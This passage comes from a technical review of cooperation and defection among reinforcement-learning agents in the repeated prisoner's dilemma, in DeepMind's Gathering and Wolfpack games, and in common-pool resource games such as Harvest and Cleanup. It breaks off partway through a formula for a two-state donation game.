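With the main settings, humans cooperated more than the learners in all twelve cases, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. More exploration raised the learners' cooperation in the three most favourable cases and lowered it, or left it at zero, in the others.

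The stability of win-stay, lose-shift explains part of this pattern. At R = 32, a player gains 18 by defecting and loses only 7 in the one round of punishment, so the strategy is not an equilibrium at any γ. Kasberger and colleagues nevertheless call it an equilibrium when they discuss the near-absence of cooperation at γ = 0.95 with extensive exploration. At R = 40 it is stable above γ = 0.67, but thorough exploration still halved cooperation at γ = 0.9, so stability was not enough to make cooperation likely.

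The learners also cooperated differently from humans. At R = 48 and γ = 0.95, 64% of them ended up cooperating only after mutual defection. This is the lose-shift policy from Bertrand and colleagues' proof, under which a pair cooperates only half the time. The policy was less common at γ = 0.9, which helps explain why cooperation fell from 66% to 60% as the learners became more patient.

Lose-shift is never an equilibrium when both players use it, because either could gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Learners can still end up using it if they stop exploring before their estimates reflect this. With enough exploration, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy in the favourable games. Humans used neither strategy and relied mainly on tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

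Starting values mattered less here than in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. The main simulations started every estimate far below the value of permanent defection, but five other starting rules, some optimistic, led to a similar mix of strategies. Initial exploration is probably the reason. After 20 updates with α = 0.15, an entry's starting value carries only about 4% of the weight in its estimate, and the rest comes from experience with a partner that was also choosing mostly at random.

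With α = 0.05, about 36% of the starting value remains after the same number of updates. This may be why about 70% of the slowest learners always defected in games with γ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, compared with about 20% at higher learning rates. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners with exact information needed an α below about 0.1, while the most cooperative plain learners in the 2011 experiments used 0.9. The best learning rate seems to depend on how long exploration lasts and how noisy each update is.

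Longer memory had no consistent effect on cooperation, but changing partners reduced it. When ten learners were randomly re-paired after each game, cooperation stayed below 10% unless γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. The remaining cooperation came mostly from grim trigger.

The human figures include rounds in which people were still learning, while the learners had finished training. People also changed partners between games, whereas the learners in the table kept the same partner. Both differences would tend to favour the learners, so they don't explain why humans cooperated more.

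### Algorithmic pricing

Kasberger and colleagues took their main settings from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, the best-known parallel to this work in economics. In that study, Q-learners set prices in a repeated market game and often arrived at prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to collude. When one seller deviated from the high price, average prices fell and then gradually recovered, a pattern that resembles punishment followed by forgiveness.

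Bertrand and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations, pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

### Predicting where cooperation appears

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) looked for a formula that predicts when memory-one learners will cooperate. The simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings, with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.1. For each combination, 100 pairs of learners with separate tables played a million rounds.

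The formula starts from a simpler world in which players choose only between grim trigger and always defect. Payoffs are rescaled so that T = 1 and P = 0, and r and −s are the rescaled values of R and S. If a share p of the population plays grim trigger, its advantage over always defect is

d(p) = p [r − (1 − γ)] − (1 − p)(1 − γ)s

Grim trigger spreads when p is above the tipping point p*, where d(p) = 0, and dies out when p is below it. Schaefer's index compares the total pull towards cooperation above the tipping point with the total pull towards defection below it:

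index = ∫ p(1 − p) d(p) dp from p* to 1, divided by ∫ p(1 − p) |d(p)| dp from 0 to p*

Cooperation starts when the index reaches γ/(1 − γ) multiplied by a correction for α and ε. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the index is 1 at γ = 0.5 and about 2,700 at γ = 0.9, while γ/(1 − γ) rises only from 1 to 9. The correction ranges from about 0.3 to 140 in the simulations, so the formula predicts some cooperation at γ = 0.9 for all the simulated values of α and ε. At γ = 0.5, the prediction depends on those values.

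Schaefer fitted the correction to the simulations and does not derive the formula from the learning rule. The formula predicts where cooperation begins better than how much occurs. Cooperation rises sharply beyond the critical value only in games where γ and R are well above what grim trigger requires. Starting all estimates at zero instead of at the value of permanent cooperation reduced cooperation, but the formula still predicted where it began.

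Schaefer also compared the simulations with 24 sets of game conditions from human experiments. Once people had some experience of the game, the correlation between human and Q-learner cooperation was consistently above 0.8. This is compatible with Kasberger and colleagues' results, because a high correlation means only that people and Q-learners tend to cooperate more in the same games, not that they cooperate equally often or use the same strategies.

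### Exploration under a shared policy

More exploration during training helped Kasberger and colleagues' learners cooperate in the most favourable games. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that more exploration reduced cooperation in a large population controlled by a single deep Q-network.

In the experiment, 900 agents were arranged on a grid, and each played its four neighbours every round. Two cooperators each received 1, and two defectors each received 0. A lone defector received 1 + D and its partner received −D, with D between 0.1 and 0.4. Each agent saw its own last action and those of its neighbours. It then chose a single action for all four games, so it couldn't punish one neighbour without punishing the others.

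The agents used Boltzmann exploration with γ = 0.99, and the temperature fell over 95,000 rounds of training. Weng and Lee then stopped learning and measured cooperation for 5,000 rounds at a fixed temperature of 0.1. Cooperation fell steadily as they increased either D or the amount of exploration early in training. The test temperature was always the same, so the decline reflects what the network had learned rather than extra random actions during the test.

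More exploration also shrank the gap between the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting. Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to learn from 900 changing agents with no information about how much they are exploring. When Weng and Lee added the current temperature and the stage of training to the network's input, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. Adding only one of these signals gave much less reliable results.

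Weng and Lee also divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Increasing exploration then reduced cooperation less, and cooperation partly recovered at high levels of exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated much less overall. They set the cut-off for collapse at 55% cooperation with one network and only 15% with ten. The comparison therefore supports the idea that sharing a network makes cooperation more sensitive to exploration, but it doesn't show that separate networks would produce more cooperation.

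The size of the population may also explain why exploration had no visible benefit. The network learned from random samples of the last 90,000 recorded experiences, which cover 100 rounds of play by all 900 agents. Two neighbours that happened to cooperate at the same time would contribute only a tiny part of that data. When just two agents play and each has its own table, the same event can change what both do in the next round.

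## DeepMind's Gathering and Wolfpack experiments

In a matrix game, cooperating and defecting are ready-made moves, and a learner only has to find out which one earns more reward. An agent that moves around a map has to learn how to cooperate or defect at the same time as it learns whether to. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained pairs of agents in two games of this kind, one about gathering apples and one about hunting. They added nothing to the algorithm to encourage cooperation, because they wanted to describe what a standard learning rule leads to by default, not to design a better one.

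### From actions to policies

Leibo and colleagues argue that matrix games leave out several features of real social dilemmas. In real dilemmas, the labels "cooperation" and "defection" apply to policies that play out over time. A single step to the left is neither cooperative nor uncooperative, but a policy of repeatedly driving a rival off the map is clearly a form of defection. Cooperation also comes in degrees, since an agent may attack its rival often, rarely or never. Players usually see only part of the world, and because their actions unfold gradually, each can notice what the other is starting to do and respond before it has finished.

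The alternative that Leibo and colleagues propose, the sequential social dilemma, keeps the incentives of a matrix game. It starts from a Markov game, in which the players' joint actions determine each player's reward and the next state of the world. The researcher then picks two sets of policies that don't overlap, one cooperative and one defecting. Let V(X, Y) be the discounted reward of a player that follows policy X while its partner follows policy Y. With one policy from each set, the four payoffs are

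R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D)

The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear).

Since greed or fear alone is enough, the definition covers more than the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues give these examples of the three classic types:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
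|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, use a narrower version that requires both greed and fear.

The researcher sorts policies into cooperative and defecting sets using a measure of behaviour and two cut-offs. If the measure is aggressiveness, policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. The definition of a sequential social dilemma includes these sets, so the same map can be a social dilemma with one choice of policies and not with another.

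A game can also meet these conditions even if cooperating sometimes lowers the players' total reward. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2.5 and S = 0, a player who starts cooperating against a defector reduces the total from 5 to 4. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) rule this out in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Their later definition, which covers any number of players, requires an agent's cooperation to raise the total reward whatever the others do.

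### The two games and the agents

In Gathering, two agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1, which grow back after a fixed number of frames. The agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice disappears from the map for a set time. Tagging a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to get apples the rival would have taken. Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of times the agents fired divided by the time both were on the map, so that the measure wouldn't fall just because longer removals left less time to shoot at a rival.

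In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf gets more when both are within the radius than a wolf gets for capturing the prey alone. The rationale is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it. Leibo and colleagues measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which is 0 if the wolves always capture the prey together and 1 if they always capture it alone.

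Each agent had its own deep Q-network, with two hidden layers of 32 units. The input was a colour image of the map around the agent, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. The network estimated the value of each of eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. The discount factor γ was 0.99 per time step.

The exploration rate ε, the probability that an agent chose at random among all eight actions, fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. Even at the end of training, exploration alone made an agent fire about once in 80 steps. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and agents trained in Gathering for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

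The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack were strictly independent learners, each with its own neural network. By contrast, the players in Bertrand and colleagues' proof share a Q-table, and Weng and Lee's 900 agents share a neural network.

### Scarce apples and large team rewards

The agents in Gathering fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged agent was removed from the game for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed how often the agents fired, they almost always fired more.

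A simple calculation shows why both settings matter. Suppose each agent collects one apple every ten steps on average, and either would collect twice as many if it were alone on the map. Suppose also that aiming the beam and hitting the rival twice takes ten steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and that the rival then disappears for 25 steps. With γ = 0.99, the attacker loses apples with a discounted value of about 0.96 and gains about 2.0, so attacking increases its total reward. If the rival disappeared for only five steps, the attacker would gain only about 0.44, less than it lost by attacking.

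An agent gains nothing by attacking its rival when apples are abundant. Leibo and colleagues note that when apples grow back very fast, one agent can't pick them quickly enough to exhaust the supply. It would therefore collect no more alone than with a rival present, however long the rival's removal lasts.

In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more often when the team reward was larger relative to the reward for a lone capture. They learned two ways of doing this. Sometimes they found each other first and then went after the prey together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited next to it until the other arrived.

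A larger capture radius also increased the number of wolves per capture, but this is weaker evidence that the wolves learned to cooperate. If two wolves hunt separately and one happens to be eight squares away when the other touches the prey, the capture counts as joint with a radius of ten but as lone with a radius of five. Some of the increase would therefore occur even if the wolves didn't change their behaviour.

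### Estimating a payoff matrix

To test whether the games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues compared cooperative and defecting policies, which they trained rather than wrote by hand. For Gathering, the cooperators were policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors were policies trained with scarce apples and long removals. For Wolfpack, the cooperators were trained with a large capture radius and a large team reward, and the defectors were trained with small values of both.

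They then drew policies from the two sets, had them play each other for an episode, and recorded the rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled, separately for each setting of the game. For example, if two peaceful agents averaged 50 apples each, two aggressive ones 30 each, and a mixed pair 65 for the aggressor and 15 for its victim, the table would be a prisoner's dilemma with T = 65, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 15.

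In Gathering, most of the settings that produced a social dilemma produced a prisoner's dilemma. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear came from the fact that an agent facing an aggressive rival did better by being aggressive too. Two aggressive agents usually took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did. Wolfpack's settings produced all three types of dilemma. In both games, some settings produced no dilemma.

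A matrix like this describes the incentives of someone choosing once between two finished policies. It doesn't predict what agents will learn, because a learning agent changes its policy a little at a time and may never come near one of the two options.

The matrix also leaves out every other policy. As the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains, an analysis based on simulated payoffs covers only the strategies the researcher included, usually a small part of those available. Mutual defection can therefore be an equilibrium of the two-by-two table but not of Gathering itself. For example, an agent that collected apples peacefully but dodged the beam well might do better against an aggressive rival than either policy in the table.

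Taking the policies from different environments also mixes differences in skill with differences in peacefulness. Agents trained among plentiful apples have had less practice at finding scarce ones, and probably less at avoiding an aggressive rival. If this makes them easier to exploit, T rises and S falls, and both changes make the game look more like a prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues warn more generally that results can reflect "artefacts of poor policy choices" instead of the structure of the game. To reduce the problem, they train one agent alone first and then add the others in stages.

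Policies can also do badly together because they trained with different partners. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by running the same experiment several times with different random seeds and pairing agents from different runs. In laser tag, a gridworld game in which agents score a point for each rival they tag, agents from different runs scored 34% less on the smallest map, and 72% less on the largest, than agents that had trained together.

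The loss was only 0.3% in a version of Gathering without tagging, where an agent can mostly ignore the other one. Peaceful collecting seems to work about equally well with any partner, but aiming at a rival may not. An aggressive policy might earn less against an unfamiliar victim than it did in training, which would make the estimate of T too low and partly offset the effect of easy victims. In Wolfpack, a wolf that learned to wait by the prey could be paired with one that learned to look for its partner first, which would make the estimate of R too low. Lanctot and colleagues mostly used a different learning algorithm, but they saw similar effects with deep Q-networks.

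*OpenSocialJax* (2026) avoids the problem of different training environments by using language models instead of trained policies. The prompts for cooperators and defectors differ only in how they describe the agent's role. Cooperators are told to care about the whole group, and defectors only about their own score. Both environments tested this way met the conditions for a sequential social dilemma. This method compares incentives more cleanly, but because the researchers assign the roles, it provides no evidence about which role an independent learner would end up in.

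### Discounting, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor γ | More tagging | More lone captures |
| Larger batch of stored experience | Less tagging | Fewer lone captures |
| Larger network | More tagging | Fewer lone captures |

The first result in Gathering arises because an agent that tags its rival gives up apples now to collect undisturbed later, once the rival is gone. In the example above, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the attacker's loss from 0.96 to 0.65 but reduces its gain from 2.0 to 0.32, so the loss exceeds the gain. An impatient agent also has less reason to learn to aim, since it heavily discounts the reward for a hit. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack.

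In Wolfpack, too, more patient wolves captured alone more often. Leibo and colleagues don't explain this result, which is harder to explain here because patience should make wolves more willing to wait for a partner. Suppose a wolf has reached the prey, its partner will arrive in ten steps, and a joint capture is worth twice as much as a lone one. Waiting is then worth 1.8 times as much as an immediate lone capture at γ = 0.99, but only 0.7 times as much at γ = 0.9.

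A high γ may make joint hunting harder to learn. The value of waiting for a partner depends on what the partner will do many steps later, and the partner is still changing its behaviour. A high γ gives errors in estimating that later behaviour more influence on the current choice. This explanation would fit the 2011 experiments by Vassiliades and colleagues, in which plain Q-learners with a high learning rate also cooperated less when γ was higher, but it is a guess that the Wolfpack experiments don't test.

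The second setting is the size of the replay batch, the store of recent experience that an agent randomly samples to train its network. Leibo and colleagues compared batches of 100,000 and one million steps, or roughly the last 100 and 1,000 episodes. They argue that a larger batch gives an agent more experience of its partner. In Gathering, this helps with both aiming and dodging, but they think it helps more with dodging, and an agent gains less from firing at a rival that is hard to hit. In Wolfpack, it helps the wolves learn to coordinate, which is the difficult part of that game.

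But a larger batch also contains older experience. Wang and colleagues point out that stored data may no longer reflect how the other agent behaves and can confuse an independent learner. An agent in Gathering then trains partly on episodes from hundreds of games ago, when its rival may have been less skilled or more random. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of older data.

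Of the three settings, only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks led to more aggression in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack, because in each game they made the more complicated policy easier to learn. To attack in Gathering, an agent has to track a moving rival, turn towards it and hit it twice, whereas it can collect apples with little regard for the other agent. In Wolfpack, cooperation is more complicated because a wolf must take account of its partner's position before making the capture, which a lone hunter can ignore. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity.

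Gathering and Wolfpack both contain settings whose estimated payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so a matrix model would treat them as the same situation. Changing the payoffs in the matrix can't represent the fact that, in Gathering, aiming a beam is harder to learn than picking apples. This limitation is the main argument for studying sequential games.

Leibo and colleagues call cooperation the "default" in Gathering and defection the default in Wolfpack. By "default" they mean the policy that is easier to learn, which is not necessarily the one that training produces. When apples were scarce in Gathering, 40 million steps of ordinary training produced aggressive agents, even though the peaceful policy is easier to learn. Ease of learning affects how soon an agent finds a policy and whether a small network can represent it, but the rewards determine whether the agent has a reason to keep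 it.

Even in Gathering, only the simplest kind of cooperation is easy. Leibo and colleagues note that fully efficient agents would still have to coordinate so that they don't both go for the same apple. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter in a larger version of the game with ten agents. When all ten ran a simple program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired, they collected 1.29 apples per step in total, compared with 4.59 for the best programs written by a language model.

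The language model wrote these programs after seeing the results of earlier versions. When those results included reward and other measures, such as equality, it wrote programs that divided the map into territories and contained no attacks. When they included only the average reward, some programs contained elaborate combat systems. This shows that an agent that never fires can still be far from an efficient cooperator, a difference that can't be detected by measuring beam use. It isn't evidence about independent learners, because all ten agents ran the same program.

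### Whether the agents could reciprocate

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a high discount factor γ can support cooperation through the threat of later punishment, but in the DeepMind games it led to more defection. The two results are compatible, because that threat works only if the partner can respond to a player's earlier actions.

The DeepMind agents had almost no means of responding to a rival's past behavior. The network received only the current image and had no recurrent layer to carry information from one step to the next. An agent could react to a rival that was approaching or lining up a shot, but it could not treat a rival that had tagged it 100 steps earlier differently from one that had always been peaceful if the two now looked the same. In Gathering, the clearest sign of an attack is the victim's absence, and that sign disappears when the victim returns.

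An agent uses the replay batch only to train its network and can't consult it when choosing an action, so the batch doesn't provide this kind of memory. Training on the batch does let the agent adapt, over many episodes, to how aggressive its rival usually is. In this respect the agents resemble the memoryless Q-learners.

An aggressive agent with no memory of the last attack fires when it has a chance to, even at a rival that has never fired. Two such agents that take turns tagging each other are therefore not retaliating, though they may look as if they are.

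Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that agents cannot maintain cooperation in two other games, a gridworld called Coins and a modified Atari game, if they play from the screen image alone, without memory. A policy that rewards past cooperation needs some record of it, and the image contains no information about how the partner behaved before.

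Tagging brought the DeepMind agents future benefits but no specific future punishment, so raising γ gave more weight to the benefits without adding a deterrent. Values of γ are also not directly comparable between matrix games and Gathering. γ applies once per round in a matrix game, after both players have made a complete choice, but at every step in Gathering. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 25-step removal in Gathering therefore has a weight of only 0.78.

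Memory would not necessarily have reversed the result. Always defecting remains an equilibrium for players with memory, and Lerer and Peysakhovich show that it can attract learners more strongly than the cooperative equilibria in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory.

Wang and colleagues obtained cooperation in Gathering by giving agents both memory and a rule for reciprocating. They first trained cooperative and defecting policies, then trained a recurrent network to estimate from the last 50 observations how cooperative the other agent was. During play, each agent chose a mixture of the two policies that was slightly more cooperative than its estimate of the other's behaviour. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both started out defecting. The experiment shows that the images contain enough information for reciprocity when an agent can remember them. It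 does not show whether ordinary independent learners would discover reciprocity, because the researchers supplied the rule.

### Opposite conclusions from the same experiments

Later researchers have cited the DeepMind experiments to support conflicting claims. Bertrand and colleagues cite them and work by Lanctot and colleagues as examples of cooperation among learning algorithms in iterated social dilemmas. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, cite them as showing that independent agents "converge to defection" even when mutual cooperation would make everyone better off.

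In Gathering, the agents learned to attack each other when apples were scarce and a hit removed a player for a long time, but they were mostly peaceful when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, they learned to hunt together when the team reward was large and alone when it was small. Wang and colleagues accurately summarise the Gathering result as agents learning more cooperative behaviour when resources are plentiful and less when they are not.

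However, much of the cooperation is weak evidence that independent learners can overcome a social dilemma. Where apples grow back faster than an agent can pick them, attacking brings no advantage, so T is no higher than R and agents are not tempted to defect. In Wolfpack, a large team reward similarly removes greed once a wolf earns more by joining a cooperative partner than by hunting alone, leaving at most a stag hunt. Agents would overcome a prisoner's dilemma only if they cooperated in settings where the estimated matrix shows both greed and fear.

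Lanctot and colleagues' experiments add little support for Bertrand and colleagues' claim. The experiments use a version of Gathering without tagging, so the agents cannot defect by attacking, and the study is about how well agents play with unfamiliar partners.

The evidence for defection is stronger, because agents became most aggressive in the settings where removing a rival was most valuable. But the experiments don't show that agents converge on defection, because Leibo and colleagues measured behaviour after a fixed amount of training and did not establish that it had reached an equilibrium. The agents also lacked the memory that makes conditional cooperation possible, so their aggression doesn't show what independent learners with memory would do in the same games.

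## Scarce and depletable resources shared by many agents

In the two-player game Gathering, apples grew back after a fixed number of frames, regardless of how many the agents had picked. An agent could take apples from its rival but could not reduce the future supply. In fisheries and pastures, however, regrowth depends on how much remains, so overharvesting can ruin the resource for everyone, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons.

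Restraint is harder when many agents share a scarce, depletable resource, because an agent that takes less bears the whole loss itself while everyone shares the benefit.

### An apple stock that can collapse

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues trained twelve independent learners to collect apples on a shared map. Each agent had its own deep Q-network with γ = 0.99, and each apple gave a reward of 1. The chance that an apple grew on an empty spot depended on how many apples were within two squares of it.

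| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

A patch that lost its last apple stayed empty until the episode ended after 1,000 steps.

Suppose one apple remains in a patch, with four empty spots close enough to it to regrow apples. An agent that leaves this apple and picks each new one as it appears gets about 0.04 apples per step, worth about 4 in total at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Eating the last apple gives a reward of 1 and ends the supply, so a sole owner should leave it. If twelve agents share the new apples equally, each agent's share is worth only 0.33, so each does better by eating the last apple, even if all the others would have left it. Heavier discounting has a similar effect, since at γ = 0.9 the future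 apples are worth only 0.36 even to a sole owner.

When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, it learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy. The algorithm can therefore learn that eating an apple now leaves fewer apples later, at least when the same agent bears the whole loss.

### More skill, fewer apples

An individual agent's reward is a poor guide to how the whole group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four other measures:

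- **Efficiency** is the total reward of all agents per step.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all twelve agents collect the same amount and 1/12 if one agent collects everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect apples. It is about 500 if they collect at a steady rate for the whole episode and about 250 if they do so until the apples run out at step 500.
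- **Peace** is the average number of agents on the map. It falls when agents tag one another, because a hit from the tagging beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

Sustainability depends only on when apples are collected, so a group that collects very few can still score well on it. The metric is informative only alongside efficiency.

The agents began by moving at random and picking the apples they came across. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, they learned to head for areas where apples were denser. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents also learned not to tag, since tagging brought no benefit while apples were plentiful.

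As the agents became still better at harvesting, they began to strip the map of apples. At the height of this second phase, none remained after about 500 steps. The harvest was lowest around episode 1,500, when the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

They then learned to tag competitors when apples were scarce, which left more for themselves. With further training, they tagged one another even when apples were more abundant. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly exceeded their original levels.

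Tagging helped the group because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at a time. For example, if each agent spends 50 steps on the map between tags, it is absent for 25 of every 75 steps, so on average eight of the twelve agents are harvesting. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource. Their main experiment supports this only in a limited sense, because the stock recovered through conflict rather than restraint. A group can score well on both efficiency and sustainability even if no agent in it would leave an apple for another agent.

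### Territory and inequality

Tagging can also give an agent something close to private ownership. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and maintained a healthy stock of apples there. It also collected more than the others, which generally depleted the rest of the map. Leaving some apples unpicked benefited the tagger because it would collect most of what grew back.

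When all twelve agents could tag, rewards were most unequal on maps with walled regions that had only one entrance, where an agent could easily keep others out. The first agent to learn this could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but not if one region had denser apples. On maps with several entrances to each region, or with no walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

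### Schelling diagrams

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram because a two-by-two payoff table can't describe a game with twelve players. For each of two choices, the diagram has a curve that plots a player's payoff against the number of other players who make a particular choice, usually cooperation.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for cooperating rises from 0 to 3 as the other player switches from defection to cooperation, and the payoff for defecting rises from 1 to 5. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases. The difference when the other player defects represents fear, and the difference when the other player cooperates represents greed.

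Perolat and colleagues compared policies that tagged with policies that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more by tagging, however many of the others tagged, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the average return was highest when five of the twelve agents tagged and seven did not.

Not tagging is therefore a poor definition of cooperation in this game. A peaceful agent removes no one, which leaves more agents competing for the same apples. When more than five agents were peaceful, one more agent giving up tagging raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other peaceful agents. Earlier in training, after 500 episodes, the same change had lowered everyone's returns, so the agents' incentives shifted as they learned, even under fixed rules.

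### Harvest and Cleanup

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games that later researchers adopted as standard tests. Both games have five agents, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

**Harvest** is a version of Perolat and colleagues' game with different regrowth rates. At each step, an apple regrows with a probability of 0.5% if one apple is nearby, 2% if there are two and 5% if there are three or more. The beam now takes 1 reward from the agent that fires it and 50 from the target. The target stays on the map, so agents can't reduce harvesting by removing one another.

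**Cleanup** has an apple field and, some distance away, a river that fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they don't grow at all. Each episode starts just above that level, so nobody can collect anything until someone cleans. An agent that is cleaning can't collect apples at the same time, and those who stay in the field benefit from its work. (A formula in the appendix would make apples grow faster as waste increases, but the main text clearly describes the opposite.)

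To draw Schelling diagrams for these games, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they prevented cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the remaining agents a small share of the group's reward. The diagrams confirm that both games are social dilemmas. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) conclude from the diagrams that each agent has an incentive to defect, but that even exploited agents earn more than they would if everyone defected.

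The rules of Cleanup imply that greed is a bigger problem than fear. If nobody cleans, everyone earns nothing, so a lone cleaner loses nothing by cleaning. An agent gains from refusing to clean only if someone else cleans. This makes the game closer to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma, and a plausible outcome is that some agents clean while others take advantage of them.

The ordinary learners in both studies used an actor-critic algorithm called A3C. Hughes and colleagues found that these learners failed to reach good collective outcomes in either game. Jaques and colleagues report that five ordinary learners earned a total reward of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, or about 18 and 97 per agent. Groups trained with an added reward for influencing one another earned much more, up to 392 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest.

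Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Jaques and colleagues tuned the settings shared by the baseline and their own method equally thoroughly for both. Lack of memory doesn't explain it either, because their networks had a recurrent layer, unlike the networks in Gathering.

The Harvest score also excludes runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The group's total in these runs was very high because only four agents were harvesting. Jaques and colleagues left the runs out, as Hughes and colleagues had done, because the high total did not reflect cooperation. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, tagging similarly raised the total by keeping some agents away from the apples.

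### Finding cooperation and sustaining it

Agents can score low because they never discovered how to cooperate, or because they cooperated and then stopped. Hughes and colleagues' explanation of their results suggests that the reason differs between the two games.

| | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| What cooperation requires | Leaving apples unpicked | Leaving the apples to clean the river |
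| What agents learn first | To collect apples quickly | To clean, at least in some cases |
| Main difficulty | Finding restraint | Sustaining the cleaning |
| Ordinary learners' total reward | 485 | 89 |

At first, agents in Cleanup have a reason to clean because they get no apples otherwise. Some cleaning must have taken place to produce the total of 89, though perhaps partly by accident. Once one agent cleans regularly, the others earn more by staying in the apple field. The cleaner is then the only one giving up time there, so it has less reason to go on cleaning.

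In Harvest, an agent is rewarded immediately for picking an apple, while the benefit of leaving it comes later and goes partly to others. An agent that briefly tries restraint mostly lowers its own reward. Perolat and colleagues' agents harvested sustainably at first, but only because they were not yet good at finding apples.

Hughes and colleagues offer this account to explain why their modified rewards worked differently in the two games, but they did not test it directly on ordinary learners. One test would be to start a group with trained cooperative policies and then let each agent continue learning from its own reward. If cooperation lasted in Harvest but not in Cleanup, that would support the distinction.

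Simpler tests show that ordinary learners do little for others when they get nothing in return. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms. In one version, an agent could press a button that gave the other agent more apples without reducing its own supply. In another, it could press a button that removed apples from a better-off agent. The ordinary learners used neither button, as expected of purely selfish agents. Jaques and colleagues gave an agent unlimited apples and the ability to release another agent from a box. Once its policy had converged, an ordinary learner never opened the box.

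### The state of the environment as memory

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift protect cooperation because players remember the last round. The environment can also provide this information. If defection damages a shared resource, an agent that sees only the resource's current state can still infer something about what happened before.

Geng and colleagues analyse a donation game with a productive state A and a degraded state B. Cooperating costs c in both states, but it gives the partner b_A in A and only b_B in B. The next state is A if both players cooperate and B if either defects. Each player sees the current state but not the partner's last action.

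Suppose the partner cooperates in both states. A player that defects once saves c now, whichever state it is in. The next state is then B instead of A, so in the next round the player receives b_B instead of b_A. If both players cooperate in that round, the state returns to A and the two histories become identical. Cooperation is therefore better if γ(b_A − b_B) > c, or

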